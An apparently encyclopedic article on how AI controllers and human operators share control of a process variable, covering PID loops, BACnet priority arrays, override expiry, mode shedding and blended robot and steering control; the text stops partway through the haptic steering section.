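# When an AI system and a human operator control the same variable

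## What it means to share control of a variable

Shared control of a variable means that an automatic controller and a person can both change the same quantity in a running machine or process. The quantity may be a temperature target in a building, the dose from a drug pump or the angle of a car's front wheels. Engineers have studied shared control since at least the 1970s, when much of the interest was in undersea robot arms. Some newer controllers are AI systems that learn their behaviour from data or in simulation, and they are taking over adjustments that skilled operators used to make by hand. The operator can usually still step in, and the process then follows a command that the controller did not issue.

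### Feedback loops, setpoints and supervisors

Many large buildings cool their air with chilled water. A refrigeration machine called a chiller cools the water, pumps send it through coils, and fans blow air over the coils. A sensor measures the temperature of the water as it leaves the chiller. A controller compares that measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and adjusts the compressor to shrink the difference. If the setpoint is 7 °C and the water leaves at 8 °C, the controller runs the compressor harder, then eases off as the readings approach 7 °C. This cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting is called a feedback loop.

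The commonest industrial version is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. If *e* is the measured temperature minus the setpoint, the controller's output *u* is

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the error that has built up over time, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the three constants. The setpoint enters the formula only through *e*, so a setpoint of 7 °C has the same effect whether a person or a program entered it.

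Someone has to choose the temperature of a building's chilled water. Warmer water lets the chiller use less electricity but removes less heat and moisture from the air, so the best temperature changes with the weather and the number of people in the building. An operator might choose one temperature for the season, while an AI system can choose a new one every 15 minutes using the weather forecast, the price of electricity and a record of how the building has responded before.

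In supervisory control, a person gives a computer occasional instructions and receives information back, while the computer closes the feedback loop by itself. A chilled-water plant, for example, runs continuously, and its operator checks it now and then and intervenes if something seems wrong. Adding an AI gives the chiller a second supervisor. The operator now oversees both the AI and the loop, but can still enter a setpoint directly. The setpoint is therefore a shared variable, meaning that both the AI and a person can change it.

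Suppose that on a mild afternoon the AI has set 9 °C. At 14:05 staff in a fourth-floor laboratory complain of damp air, and the operator types in 6 °C. This command is an override, which replaces the AI's command on the shared variable. At 14:15 the AI runs its next calculation. Because it has no humidity reading from the laboratory, its best answer is still 9 °C, and it writes that value. If the plant keeps the latest number it received, the override has lasted ten minutes. The operator has gone upstairs to look at the laboratory and has no reason to suspect that the setting has changed back.

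Arbitration is any rule that turns competing commands into the one value that reaches the equipment. A plant might, for example, hold an operator's command of 6 °C until the operator releases it. Because arbitration and equipment limits can both change a command, engineers distinguish the commanded value, which a person or system requested, from the applied value, which the equipment received. If an operator requests 3 °C on a chiller whose frost protection prevents settings below 5 °C, the commanded value is 3 °C and the applied value is 5 °C.

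### Trading control and sharing it

The standard terms go back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), an MIT review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan and Verplank say that a human and a computer share control when they are "working on the same task at the same time", and trade control when they work on it at different times.

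Under traded control in the building, the operator would switch the setpoint to manual, the AI would stop writing to it, and one of them would later hand it back. Under shared control, both would act at once. One form of sharing, blended control, uses a formula to combine the two commands. An even weighting of 6 °C and 9 °C gives 7.5 °C, which neither side asked for and which may leave the laboratory damp. Sharing makes more sense for a steering wheel, where a motor and a driver can both apply force and respond to each other's push. This is haptic shared control, in which a physical device couples the two parties.

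De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that the distinction between shared and traded control applies to each control input separately. If a car has a steering wheel that applies guiding forces and a cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle in front, the driver shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed. If an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the foot replaces the cruise control, the driver shares control of both. Asking whether a whole car or plant has "shared control" is therefore too coarse.

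A trade can also begin in different ways. A driver may press a button, or emergency braking may switch itself on and override the driver when there is no time to ask. De Winter and colleagues list further triggers from earlier research, such as the vehicle's location or signs that the driver is distracted. All of these count as traded control, although emergency braking, unlike a button press, happens without the driver knowing in advance.

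Sharing in the strict sense also requires a task that either party could, in the right conditions, do alone. An AI that only gives advice, such as recommending 9 °C and leaving the operator to type it in, is not sharing control, because the operator still makes the decision and carries it out. Nor do the fast inner computer loops that keep some military aircraft stable count as shared control, since no pilot could do that job unaided. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists stretch "shared control" to cover any imperfect automation in which a person has a vital role, and that many of those systems are traded control with a person watching.

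The chilled-water afternoon fits neither definition well. The operator and the AI acted at different times, as in trading, but neither gave up control of the setpoint. The operator believed they had traded control, but the AI's program had no provision for a trade. Trading works only if the side without control stops issuing commands or something blocks them.

Researchers still disagree about which arrangement is better. De Winter and colleagues wrote their paper as a debate, with one author defending haptic shared control for cars and another defending traded control. They concluded that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. This is more a reasoned guess than a measured result, since by their own account only a few studies had compared the two directly.

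### Authority, ability and responsibility

Knowing who acts when does not settle who ought to act. In *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012) base their account of human-machine cooperation on four concepts: ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ordinary speech blurs these concepts, since "the operator is in charge" can mean that the operator has any of the four.

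Ability is having the means and the skill to do the task. Authority is the right and the technical power to make one's command take effect, and even those two halves can come apart: a technician may know the password without having permission to use it, and a manager may have permission but no login. Control is the influence that someone is actually having on the variable at a given moment. Responsibility is having to answer for the result. At 14:20 in the building, five minutes after the AI's last calculation, they fall out like this:

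| | Operator | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Knows about the damp laboratory; cannot recalculate the setpoint every 15 minutes | Can recalculate every 15 minutes; has no reading from the laboratory |
| Authority | May enter any setpoint, but the next AI command replaces it | May write a new setpoint at every calculation |
| Control | None, until the operator returns to the screen | Holds the water at 9 °C |
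| Responsibility | Answers to the laboratory for its air | None of its own; the building's owner and the AI's supplier answer for it |

The operator is responsible for the laboratory's air but has lost control of the water temperature, and the operator's authority expires every fifteen minutes. The AI has the opposite problem, because it has authority over a decision but lacks a measurement it needs to make it. A better AI model would fix neither problem. A humidity sensor would extend the AI's ability, and a rule that kept the operator's command in force would match the operator's authority to their responsibility.

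### Learned controllers in working plants

Industrial plants already use AI controllers of this general kind. On 28 October 2025 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, announced that it had deployed several at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi energy company. They control the unit that removes acid gases from raw natural gas. The unit washes the gas with a solution of amines, which absorb hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, then heats the solution with steam to drive those gases off so the solution can be reused. Too little amine or steam leaves the gas impure, and too much wastes money.

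Yokogawa's controllers use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Yokogawa developed the algorithm, FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), jointly with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, Yokogawa first built a simulator of the plant, trained the AI agents in it and evaluated their reliability. It then connected them to CENTUM VP, its plant control system, so that the plant's existing safety functions would still apply. The work was done in three phases, each of which put more of the unit under the agents' control.

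The companies reported that the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and that the process was steadier even as outdoor conditions changed. These are the vendor's initial figures, published while a detailed evaluation was under way.

Yokogawa also reported a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention" but gave no figure. This claim is harder to interpret than the savings, because a count of interventions doesn't show why they fell. The agents may have left operators less to correct, but operators may also have been watching less closely or no longer able to tell when a correction was due.

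In an earlier installation, the AI took over two valves that operators had worked by hand. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote for a French news site, describes a 35-day trial in early 2022 at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. An FKDPP controller ran the valves on a distillation column for butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant later adopted the controller permanently. In this comparison, also from a single site, the controller used 40% less steam to hold the liquid level than the operators had.

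AI control had been a special project for Yokogawa, but the company says AI functions are now standard equipment in its control system. The new version went on sale on 19 November 2026. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces that it supports "AI control" and includes "AI estimation". According to Le Fil IA, an AI control block runs in the same plant-floor controller as the ordinary loops and calculates commands from an FKDPP model. AI estimation runs on a separate station, infers quantities such as a concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows, and displays how much each measurement contributed. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems in over 100 countries since 1975, so a standard function could spread widely.

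The AI is intended for operations that neither PID loops nor more advanced conventional methods have managed to automate, so it acts on the same variables that experienced operators still adjust by hand while balancing quality, output and energy use.

Yokogawa says little about the operator's role. The operator monitors the AI block from the usual workstation, as with a PID loop. The company running the plant evaluates the trained model before putting it into service. At Yokkaichi the safety interlocks stayed in place, and the production team said it could simply stop the AI and return to normal operation. An earlier announcement, *Yokogawa releases next generation of CENTUM VP integrated production control system* (H2Tech, 2025), describes future systems that respond with minimal human interaction and free operators for "higher-level optimization tasks". It defines autonomous control AI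 as able to respond to unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", so the plant still needs an operator who notices in time when a situation is beyond what the AI can handle.

On the screen, a learned controller is comparable to a PID loop. But a PID loop has one setpoint, so an operator can tell which way it will push the variable, while a learned controller that balances several goals may move a valve for reasons the operator can't find in any single reading. A stop button lets the operator shut the AI off, but it doesn't settle what should happen when the operator wants to change one value and keep the AI running, as in the building at 14:05.

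### Pumps, cars and four design questions

The same problem arises outside industry. Automated insulin delivery systems read a glucose sensor on the wearer's body every few minutes and adjust the flow from an insulin pump. The wearer can also order a dose by hand, typically before a meal, and the controller has to account for that insulin in its next calculation.

Partially automated cars steer and control their speed on some roads while a driver supervises. The driver can turn the wheel or press a pedal at any moment, and must take over when the system reaches its limits.

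Chillers, gas plants, pumps and cars differ in how fast things go wrong and in how much training the person has had. The designer of each still has to answer four questions:

- **Whose command applies?** With 6 °C from the operator and 9 °C from the AI, the plant needs a rule, such as an order of priority, that yields one applied value.
- **What does the controller do meanwhile?** While the operator's 6 °C stands, the AI could pause, or go on calculating setpoints that have no effect. It could also treat the colder water as a disturbance and try to cancel it through some other variable, such as the fan speed.
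- **What does the person see?** A screen that displays only "9 °C" does not tell the operator who set it, whether the override is still in force or what the AI will do next.
- **How does control return?** The override might end on a timer, at the press of a button or when the laboratory has dried out. The setpoint might then jump from 6 °C to 9 °C at once or climb there over an hour.

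## Ranking commands: priorities, modes and expiry

When the operator typed 6 °C at 14:05 and the AI wrote 9 °C at 14:15, the plant kept the newer number. Engineers call this arbitration rule last-write-wins. A plant can follow this rule without anyone choosing it, because a setpoint stored as a single number holds whatever a person or program put there last. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays*, a help page for building management software, describes how the system overwrites a point's present value with the new one when the point has no ranking of commands.

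### Last write wins

Neither side gets an error message under this rule. The operator's screen confirms 6 °C, the AI's program receives its own confirmation ten minutes later, and each confirmation is correct when it appears. The side that writes more often, which is nearly always the software, controls the variable most of the time.

Schneider Electric's support article *Forcing a value from the BACnet front-end will be overridden* describes a building controller that runs a script once a second. If a line in the script turns an output off, an operator who forces the output on keeps it on for at most a second. Schneider's fix adds an override flag and an override value to the script. The script applies the operator's value while the flag is on and returns to its own when the flag goes off. This works, but the rule for choosing between the two values is inside the script, so any other script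 or AI added later needs the same check, or it will overwrite the operator's value again.

A slower program makes the fault harder to notice. In an example from EnOcean's *Datapoint Update Priorities*, a person sets a room to "occupied" for a service visit, and the next scheduled change sets it back to "unoccupied". The override might last five minutes or all night, depending on the time of day.

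Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority sharing in human-robot systems*, divide authority over a resource into three rights of increasing strength. Access is the right to use the resource, preemption is the right to take it from the other party, and a control guarantee is the assurance that the other party cannot take it back. Last-write-wins lets both parties preempt and gives neither a guarantee. They can therefore take control from each other indefinitely, a situation Mercier and colleagues call inefficient or even dangerous.

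The experimenters also staged such a conflict with 14 operators. While each operator was steering a ground robot by hand to identify a target, the robot began driving back to base in response to a simulated failing battery. Ten operators kept trying to identify the target as the robot continued its return.

### BACnet's sixteen slots

BACnet, a standard communication protocol for building equipment, gives the operator a guarantee against lower-ranked programs by storing competing commands side by side. ASHRAE (2025), the American engineering society that publishes the standard, reproduces the rule in an official interpretation. It applies to any "commandable" property, meaning a value that comes with its own table of 16 slots, the priority array. The device handles commands like this:

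1. A person or program sends a value with a priority from 1 (highest) to 16 (lowest). If the sender gives no priority, the device assumes 16.
2. The device stores the value in the slot with that number. Slots that hold no command contain the marker Null.
3. The device looks through the slots from 1 downwards and applies the first value it finds.
4. To release a command, the sender writes Null to the same slot, and the device applies the next value down.
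5. If all 16 slots contain Null, the device applies a stored value called Relinquish_Default.

Null is not zero. An operator who tries to release a chiller by writing 0 has commanded water at 0 °C.

According to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, levels 1 and 2 are for manual and automatic life safety, 5 is for critical equipment control such as defrosting, 6 is for minimum running and resting times, and 8 is for the manual operator. Each site can assign the others. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) puts schedules at 15 and leaves 14 to the user. Level 14 is a sensible choice for an AI because its commands would then override the schedule it is there to improve on, but not the operator's commands.

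Here is the chilled-water afternoon again, this time with a priority array and a default of 7 °C:

| Time | Event | Slot 8 (operator) | Slot 14 (AI) | Applied value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | AI writes 9 °C | Null | 9 °C | 9 °C |
| 14:05 | Operator writes 6 °C | 6 °C | 9 °C | 6 °C |
| 14:15 | AI writes 9 °C again | 6 °C | 9 °C | 6 °C |
| 22:00 | AI writes 11 °C for an empty building | 6 °C | 11 °C | 6 °C |
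| 08:30 | AI has since written 9 °C; operator writes Null | Null | 9 °C | 9 °C |

The override now stays in effect after the AI's next calculation. If the AI had also written Null to its own slot by 08:30, the chiller would have gone to 7 °C.

The ranking protects the operator only if the AI has a level of its own. Within a single level, the newest command replaces the previous one. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* shows this with a device that replaces 70 with 80 at priority 8. If an installer gives the AI level 8 to make sure its commands take effect, the AI shares the operator's level and the last write wins again. A level ranked just below 8 can also cause problems. *Lighting Control* documents a system that puts permanent overrides at level 8 and temporary ones at 13, so an AI at level 12 would take precedence over every temporary override in the building.

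A device can also accept a command without applying it. In *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* (2026), researchers sent the value 50 at priority 8 to a lighting object in a test installation in an educational building. Their software reported "Property was updated", but the object was under a priority 2 command at the time, so the new command need not have changed the lights. The message confirmed only that the device had processed the request. Johnson Controls' *What is a command?* describes a screen that shows users the priority array and alerts them if a command is not the highest priority. An AI has to read the array to get the same information.

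The most serious problem arises when a setpoint has no priority array, which BACnet makes optional for some objects. If the AI writes 9 °C at priority 14 to such a setpoint, the device ignores the priority and overwrites the operator's 6 °C. Under the rule ASHRAE reproduces, sending a Null to an ordinary numeric setpoint without a priority array changes nothing, but the device still reports success. An installer who only checks for error messages will wrongly conclude that both ranking and release work.

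### Commands that nobody withdraws

When the operator goes home at 17:30, the 6 °C value stays in slot 8. The priority array doesn't link that value to the damp laboratory, so the chiller keeps making 6 °C water after the laboratory has dried out. The AI's calculations have no effect while the value remains there.

For *Managing Commercial HVAC Systems*, Balaji, Weibel and Agarwal (2016) interviewed ten people who run or advise on building systems, from organisations that included five institutions with more than 870 buildings. An energy consultant called forgotten overrides "extremely common" and said that a change meant to be temporary "just stays for weeks or years". The management software kept a limited record of past actions and had no place for a note, so a colleague could not tell whether an override was part of a repair in progress or had been forgotten. According to the interviews,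 operators make the change in a hurry and are then too busy to return to it, but ten interviews are too few to establish how often this happens.

The AI can also cause the opposite failure. Suppose its server crashes at 03:00, after it has written 11 °C to slot 14 for a cool, empty building. At noon the building is full and the air is humid, but slot 14 still holds 11 °C. The schedule has written a usable 7 °C to slot 15, but the crashed program's command outranks it. An operator's override in slot 8 can hide the fault for days. When the operator releases it, the chiller switches to a value that the AI calculated for a different day.

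Holding the last command is sometimes the right response to a failure. An article in the BACnet Journal (2022) recommends it for the drives that control fan speed. If the upstream controller fails, the drive keeps the last good pressure setpoint and the building keeps its ventilation. This is sound when the pressure target would have stayed the same anyway. An AI that recalculates every 15 minutes is tracking a best value that keeps changing, so its last command goes out of date much sooner.

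A watchdog timer switches equipment to a preset state when commands stop arriving. Johnson Controls' *Network occupancy override timeout* (2024) describes equipment that receives regular writes from the building's central system. If none arrives within the default limit of 15 minutes, the equipment reverts to its "occupied" state, which may waste energy but keeps people comfortable. For an AI that writes every 15 minutes, the limit would have to be longer, perhaps 35 minutes, so that one late calculation doesn't trigger the timer.

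The timer belongs in the equipment, because a crashed program may be unable to undo its changes. *Quiver* (Koh, Balaji and colleagues, 2016) instead used software to undo them. It ran experiments on a university building at a priority level assigned by the facilities department, recorded each point it changed and that point's default value in a database, and restored the defaults after every experiment or crash. This covers a failed experiment, but the restoration fails if the server or network it depends on is lost.

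BACnet can also record the source of the value in each slot in one array and the time of each command in another (ASHRAE, 2024). A monitoring program could use these arrays to flag any AI command more than half an hour old and any operator command older than a working shift.

### Modes in process plants

Process plants such as refineries often use modes instead to decide who has control. A mode determines which party's number a control loop uses, and the loop ignores the others. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manual for instruments on a digital plant network, describes the modes of a PID block, the software that runs one feedback loop. Someone might want to write either of two numbers, the setpoint or the output that goes to a valve or motor.

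| Mode | Source of the setpoint | Source of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (Man) | Not used | Operator |
| Automatic (Auto) | Operator | PID calculation |
| Cascade (Cas) | Another control block | PID calculation |
| Remote cascade (RCas) | Host computer | PID calculation |
| Remote output (ROut) | Not used | Host computer |

An AI running on the host computer can work in either remote mode. In remote cascade, it chooses the water temperature and the PID loop adjusts the valve to reach it. In remote output, the AI positions the valve itself, with no PID loop to correct its mistakes.

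An operator who wants 6 °C switches the block from remote cascade to automatic and types the number. The AI may keep writing to its own input, but the block no longer uses it. This is traded control, and the block enforces it. The operator needs one more step than with a BACnet override, but the mode shows who controls the setpoint.

Rosemount's block has a target mode, which someone has requested, and an actual mode, which it is running in. The two can differ because the block changes mode by itself when it loses something it needs. For example, it reverts to manual if its sensor measurement goes bad.

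The block also changes mode when the host computer stops communicating, which engineers call mode shedding. In remote cascade, the host has to keep sending setpoints marked as good within a set time. If it stops, the block sheds to automatic. From remote output, the block sheds to manual. The block and a local operator can run either of these new modes without the host. A plant engineer can adjust the time limit and choose what the block does when it expires. If the limit is too short, ordinary network delays will cause the AI to lose control of the block. Rosemount advises increasing the limit in its troubleshooting table.

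Shedding takes control away from a computer that has stopped communicating, but it doesn't supply a better value. After a drop to automatic, the block normally keeps working towards the AI's last setpoint until an operator enters another. After a drop to manual, the valve stays where it was while the process around it changes. The operator therefore needs an alarm as well as a mode change, and a plant that may have nobody at the screen needs a fallback value chosen in advance.

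Engineers give that fallback more attention in newer designs. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of control from remote data centres, recommends that the local controller switch to a fallback verified in advance when the cloud controller misses its deadline. It also describes controllers that send a short sequence of future commands so that the equipment can keep running through a brief loss of contact. Unlike a single setpoint in slot 14, such a sequence has an end.

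Rosemount's block also reports to the host the setpoint it is actually using, after any limits and ramping. The host needs this feedback to respond to a limit or mode change, and to avoid integral windup, in which a controller accumulates corrections that never reach the plant.

### How an override should end

An override can end when a timer runs out, when a person releases it, or when the next shift declines to renew it, and each method fails differently.

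Overrides that expire on a timer are common in buildings. In the building where Koh and colleagues ran their experiments, pressing a button on the thermostat at night or at the weekend switched a room to "occupied" for two hours. *Operator Task for Desigo Automation* describes a Siemens function that writes an operator's value at priority 8, for 30 minutes by default. Schneider Electric lets a site set a maximum length for all overrides, which also removes the option of a permanent override.

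A timer suits a problem with a known end time. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, simulated a community centre where older people stayed until 22:00 but the heating dropped back at 20:00. A staff override removed the two hours of discomfort and used an extra 77 kWh. The data were synthetic, but an override in that building could expire at 22:00. But nobody can say at 14:05 when a laboratory will be dry. With a two-hour timer, the water goes back to 9 °C at 16:05 whether or not the air has improved, and the operator may only find out from the next complaint. A Desigo timer may also expire earlier or later than the operator expects, because it follows the time on the automation station, which may differ from the time on the operator's computer.

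Mushkani also proposes a standard for city systems in which the time limit depends on who intervenes. A duty engineer could stop an algorithm for four hours, a municipal controller could pause it for 72 hours, and a civic board could hold it for 30 days. Even the engineer's stop would have to be logged for review. These limits keep urgent action easy without letting one person on duty make it permanent.

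Requiring a person to release an override explicitly prevents the AI from resuming control unannounced. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes trials of a learning controller, BCOOLER, in commercial buildings. The existing rule-based control ran by default, and the AI's recommendations took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. If anyone disabled the AI by hand, Trane, the company operating the building controls, had to flip the switch again before it could resume. The AI would therefore stay off if everyone forgot about it. Forgotten overrides can also cause problems, as the consultant whom Balaji and colleagues interviewed had seen fan drives switched to manual and left running at full speed.

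Confirmation at shift change gives the decision to someone who may not have made the original override. That person needs a usable list. Trane's *Override Details* describes one that gives the time of each override, the equipment affected, the requested value, the priority and, for some timed overrides, the time remaining. It doesn't include the reason for an override, but the Johnson Controls command screen lets an operator attach one in a note, such as "damp air, fourth-floor lab". Operators may start confirming overrides without checking them. One operator whom Balaji and colleagues met had more than 100,000 unresolved alerts on her system, and a long list of overrides at the end of a shift could easily be neglected too. Many buildings also have no night shift to hand over to.

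The methods work better together. For the chilled water, the operator could enter a reason and a review time, and the screen could prompt for a renewal before that time. If nobody answers and only energy is at stake, the override can lapse. But if the override protects people or equipment, or if a technician may be working on the machine, it should stay in force and the prompt should go to someone else.

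An energy manager in the same interviews wanted the software to warn operators earlier, as they enter an override: "This is going to cost the university $40,000 this year, are you sure?" An AI with a model of the building could supply that estimate. But a message that showed the cost without the reason for the override, such as the damp laboratory, would push the operator towards the AI's goal.

### While the AI is outranked

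An AI that shares a setpoint with a person first has to detect that the person has taken control of it. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents built on large language models change setpoints at a working air-drying plant in South Korea. A separate layer of fixed code checked that the agent was allowed to change that point, that the value was in range, that no person had written to the plant recently, and that the change respected limits on its size and frequency. If a command passed, the layer wrote the value and read it back. It logged every command, including those it refused. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs.

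Checking for a recent human command is a good safeguard in a plant without ranked slots. But the agent may write again once the command no longer counts as recent, so the cutoff acts as an expiry time that the operator never chose. A priority array is clearer because the operator's command stands as long as slot 8 holds a number, however old the command is.

The AI should then stop trying to impose its value. Writing 9 °C more often has no effect. Writing it at level 7 would defeat the purpose of the ranking, and so would writing Null to slot 8, which cancels the operator's command without leaving a competing value in the log. The installer should make both impossible by restricting the AI's account to level 14. Siemens' software already ties the levels a user can command or release to that user's privileges. Permissions can't stop the AI from warming the air again through another variable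 it controls, so the AI must be designed to recognize that an operator who asks for colder water also wants the drier air that comes with it.

The AI can still usefully show the value it would choose. A display might read "Applied: 6 °C, operator, since 14:05. AI would choose: 9 °C." It is better to show the 9 °C on the display than to write it to slot 14. If the AI writes Null to its slot while it is outranked, the chiller goes to the schedule or the 7 °C default when the operator's command is released, even if the AI has crashed. The drawback is that the plant may run at that value for up to 15 minutes before the AI's next calculation.

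After that the AI waits for the operator to release the override. If the humidity reading improves, the AI can suggest a release, but it should not act as if the operator had already agreed. Waiting loses some of the savings, and the loss will be greatest where people override often. *IOGRUCloud* (2026), an account of climate control in more than 30 indoor growing facilities, reports that sites which went straight to autonomous control had more manual overrides than those which began with observation only and added autonomy over several weeks. A run of overrides may therefore mean that autonomy was introduced too quickly, and a more insistent AI would make that problem worse.

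The operator's command must also reach the chiller without passing through the AI. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of language models in heating and cooling, sets minimum requirements for deployment that include an override that works when the model is unavailable. If the operator can enter 6 °C only by asking the AI, they lose control during an outage, just when they need it.

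## Combining both commands at once

Blended control combines the operator's and the AI's commands, whereas a priority array applies only one command. Engineers use blending mostly for robots and vehicles, where the person steers continuously and the AI can correct an imprecise movement as it happens.

### The blending formula

The most common formula is a weighted sum. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a review of robot arms, cursors and rehabilitation devices, write it as

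u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_AI

Here u_human and u_AI are the two commands and u is the result. The weight α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the person has full control, at α = 1 the AI does, and for values in between, they share control. The commands can be positions, speeds or forces, as long as both are the same kind of quantity.

The even blend of 6 °C and 9 °C that gave the chiller 7.5 °C has an α of 0.5. Lowering α to 0.2 gives 6.6 °C. An operator who notices that the blended setpoint is warmer than the one they entered might compensate by asking for colder water, but at α = 0.5 they would have to enter 3 °C to get 6 °C. If frost protection rejects entries below 5 °C, the coldest water they can get is 7 °C. A blend therefore doesn't guarantee the operator control unless α can fall to 0.

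Some systems avoid the problem by dividing the task. Farhadi and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the person positions a robot's hand while the robot sets the hand's orientation or grip. Both act at the same time, but each variable has only one controller, so no commands need to be averaged.

### Setting the weight

The simplest choice is a fixed α. The person can learn how strongly the AI alters their commands, because the share never changes. The drawback is that the AI has the same influence when it is wrong as when it is right.

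Many systems instead raise α as the AI becomes more confident about what the person is trying to do. Working this out from the person's behaviour is called intent inference. Farhadi and colleagues describe three approaches. Probabilistic methods update the probability of each possible goal. Neural networks learn to predict intentions from signals such as muscle activity or gaze, but they need a lot of training data and are poor at predicting intentions that were missing from it. Model-based methods start from a theory of how people move or choose, and infer the goal that best explains what the person did.

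Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, used a probabilistic method for a robot arm that picks items out of a bin. The operator moves the arm with a game controller while watching a camera view, and an eye tracker records where they look. The program starts with six equally likely targets and updates its belief in each one using Bayes' rule:

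new belief ∝ old belief × P(movement | target) × P(gaze | target)

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the operator is equally likely to be reaching for a cup or a box. Their movement is three times as probable if they are reaching for the cup than if they are reaching for the box, and their gaze is four times as probable. The odds become 12 to 1 in favor of the cup, so its probability rises from 50% to 92%. The real program also smooths each update, so a stray glance has less effect.

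The program then has to turn six beliefs into one measure of confidence. It uses entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread:

Ĥ = −(Σ b · log b) / log 6

where *b* is the belief in each target. Ĥ is 1 when all six are equally likely and 0 when the program is certain. If one target has 90% and the other five have 2% each, Ĥ is 0.27.

At each step, Genua and colleagues' program searches for a movement that keeps the arm close to both where the operator is steering (weight Ĥ) and the likely targets (weight 1 − Ĥ). It doesn't average two finished commands. Leaving aside speed limits and obstacles, though, the best position is the weighted average of the two, so the method behaves like the blending formula with α = 1 − Ĥ, which would be 0.73 in the example.

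Twenty participants used this system and two alternatives to pick up three items in a set order. They averaged 4.4 seconds per item with this system, 11.2 with a method that knew the target in advance but helped only near it, and 24.7 with one that weighted every target by distance. The items lay close together, which made distance a poor guide to the intended one. Participants rated how in control they felt at 5.65 out of 7 with this system and 5.80 with the method that knew the target, a difference that was not statistically significant.

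The formula also has two weaknesses that this task didn't test. The beliefs always add up to 1 across the listed targets, so the program cannot represent an operator who wants something not on the list. The formula can also give a fairly high confidence when no single target is favoured. If two neighbouring objects have 50% each, Ĥ is 0.39 and α is 0.61, even though the AI is pulling the arm towards the gap between them.

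A third option is to set α by risk, for instance by raising it as an obstacle gets closer, so that the AI has the most influence when a mistake would do the most harm. This helps if the AI has detected a hazard that the person missed, but not if the AI missed it too. Being sure of the person's goal doesn't give the AI evidence that the path to it is clear.

### When the average is worse than either command

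Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle in the middle of a wide road. The driver steers to pass it 2 m to the left, which counts as −2, and the AI steers to pass it 2 m to the right, or +2. With equal weights,

u = 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 = 0

The car drives straight into an obstacle that both of them had planned to miss.

A different weight is unlikely to help. The car's position is 4α − 2, so if its centre must stay at least 1.9 m from the obstacle's, only an α below 0.025 or above 0.975 avoids a collision. An α that rises smoothly with risk can cause the same crash, because it passes through the middle of its range as the car approaches the obstacle.

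Averaging two commands is safe only when every value between them is acceptable. This is usually the case when a driver and an AI want 48 and 52 km/h on an empty road. But if one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average may steer into it. Averaging also fails in the laboratory if only 6 °C water will dry the air.

The failure can also be less dramatic. *From Shared Control to Symbiosis* (Varga, Ianniello and colleagues, 2026) simulated a person and an automatic controller jointly pushing a point, with equal weights, towards slightly different goals 0.6 units apart. The point reached neither goal. The published control settings imply that it stopped about 0.25 units from the person's goal and 0.35 from the automation's, where the two sides kept pushing against each other indefinitely with equal force.

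Varga and colleagues then made the automation gradually shift its goal towards the person's. Every 25 milliseconds, the goal moved by up to 2% of the remaining distance, and it moved faster when the two inputs conflicted more. As the goals converged, the two inputs gradually stopped opposing each other. However, the simulation gave the person's goal directly to the automation, so the automation didn't have to infer it, which is the hardest part of the problem.

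In the obstacle example, the driver and the AI need to agree on a side before the system combines their steering. The AI can follow the driver's choice by planning from the current steering angle, so that a driver who has started to turn left gets help going left. A program can also enforce a minimum distance from obstacles whatever the weighting, as Genua and colleagues' program does for the obstacles it knows about.

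Another solution is to choose between complete plans. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a vessel that an operator supervises from shore. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, responds if the vessel's cameras pick up something unusual, such as a fire or a flag that warns of divers. It selects one short manoeuvre from a numbered set of paths over open water, or it can hold the vessel in place. This covers the time until the operator takes over.

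The operator takes over through what Christensen and colleagues call a "direct joystick override blend", which gives the joystick hard priority. In the formula, α is therefore 0 while the operator is steering. The draft international code for autonomous ships requires navigation automation to be "capable of being overridden at all times", so a blend that left the AI a permanent share of control would be hard to justify. Christensen and colleagues tested the sequence, from alert to joystick override, on the water in a harbour.

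### Two torques on one steering wheel

Haptic shared control combines the two commands at the steering wheel, which responds to the sum of the driver's torque (turning force) and a motor's, together with the forces from the tyres.

In its simplest form the motor behaves like a spring attached to the angle that the AI has chosen:

τ_AI = k_AI · (θ_AI − θ)

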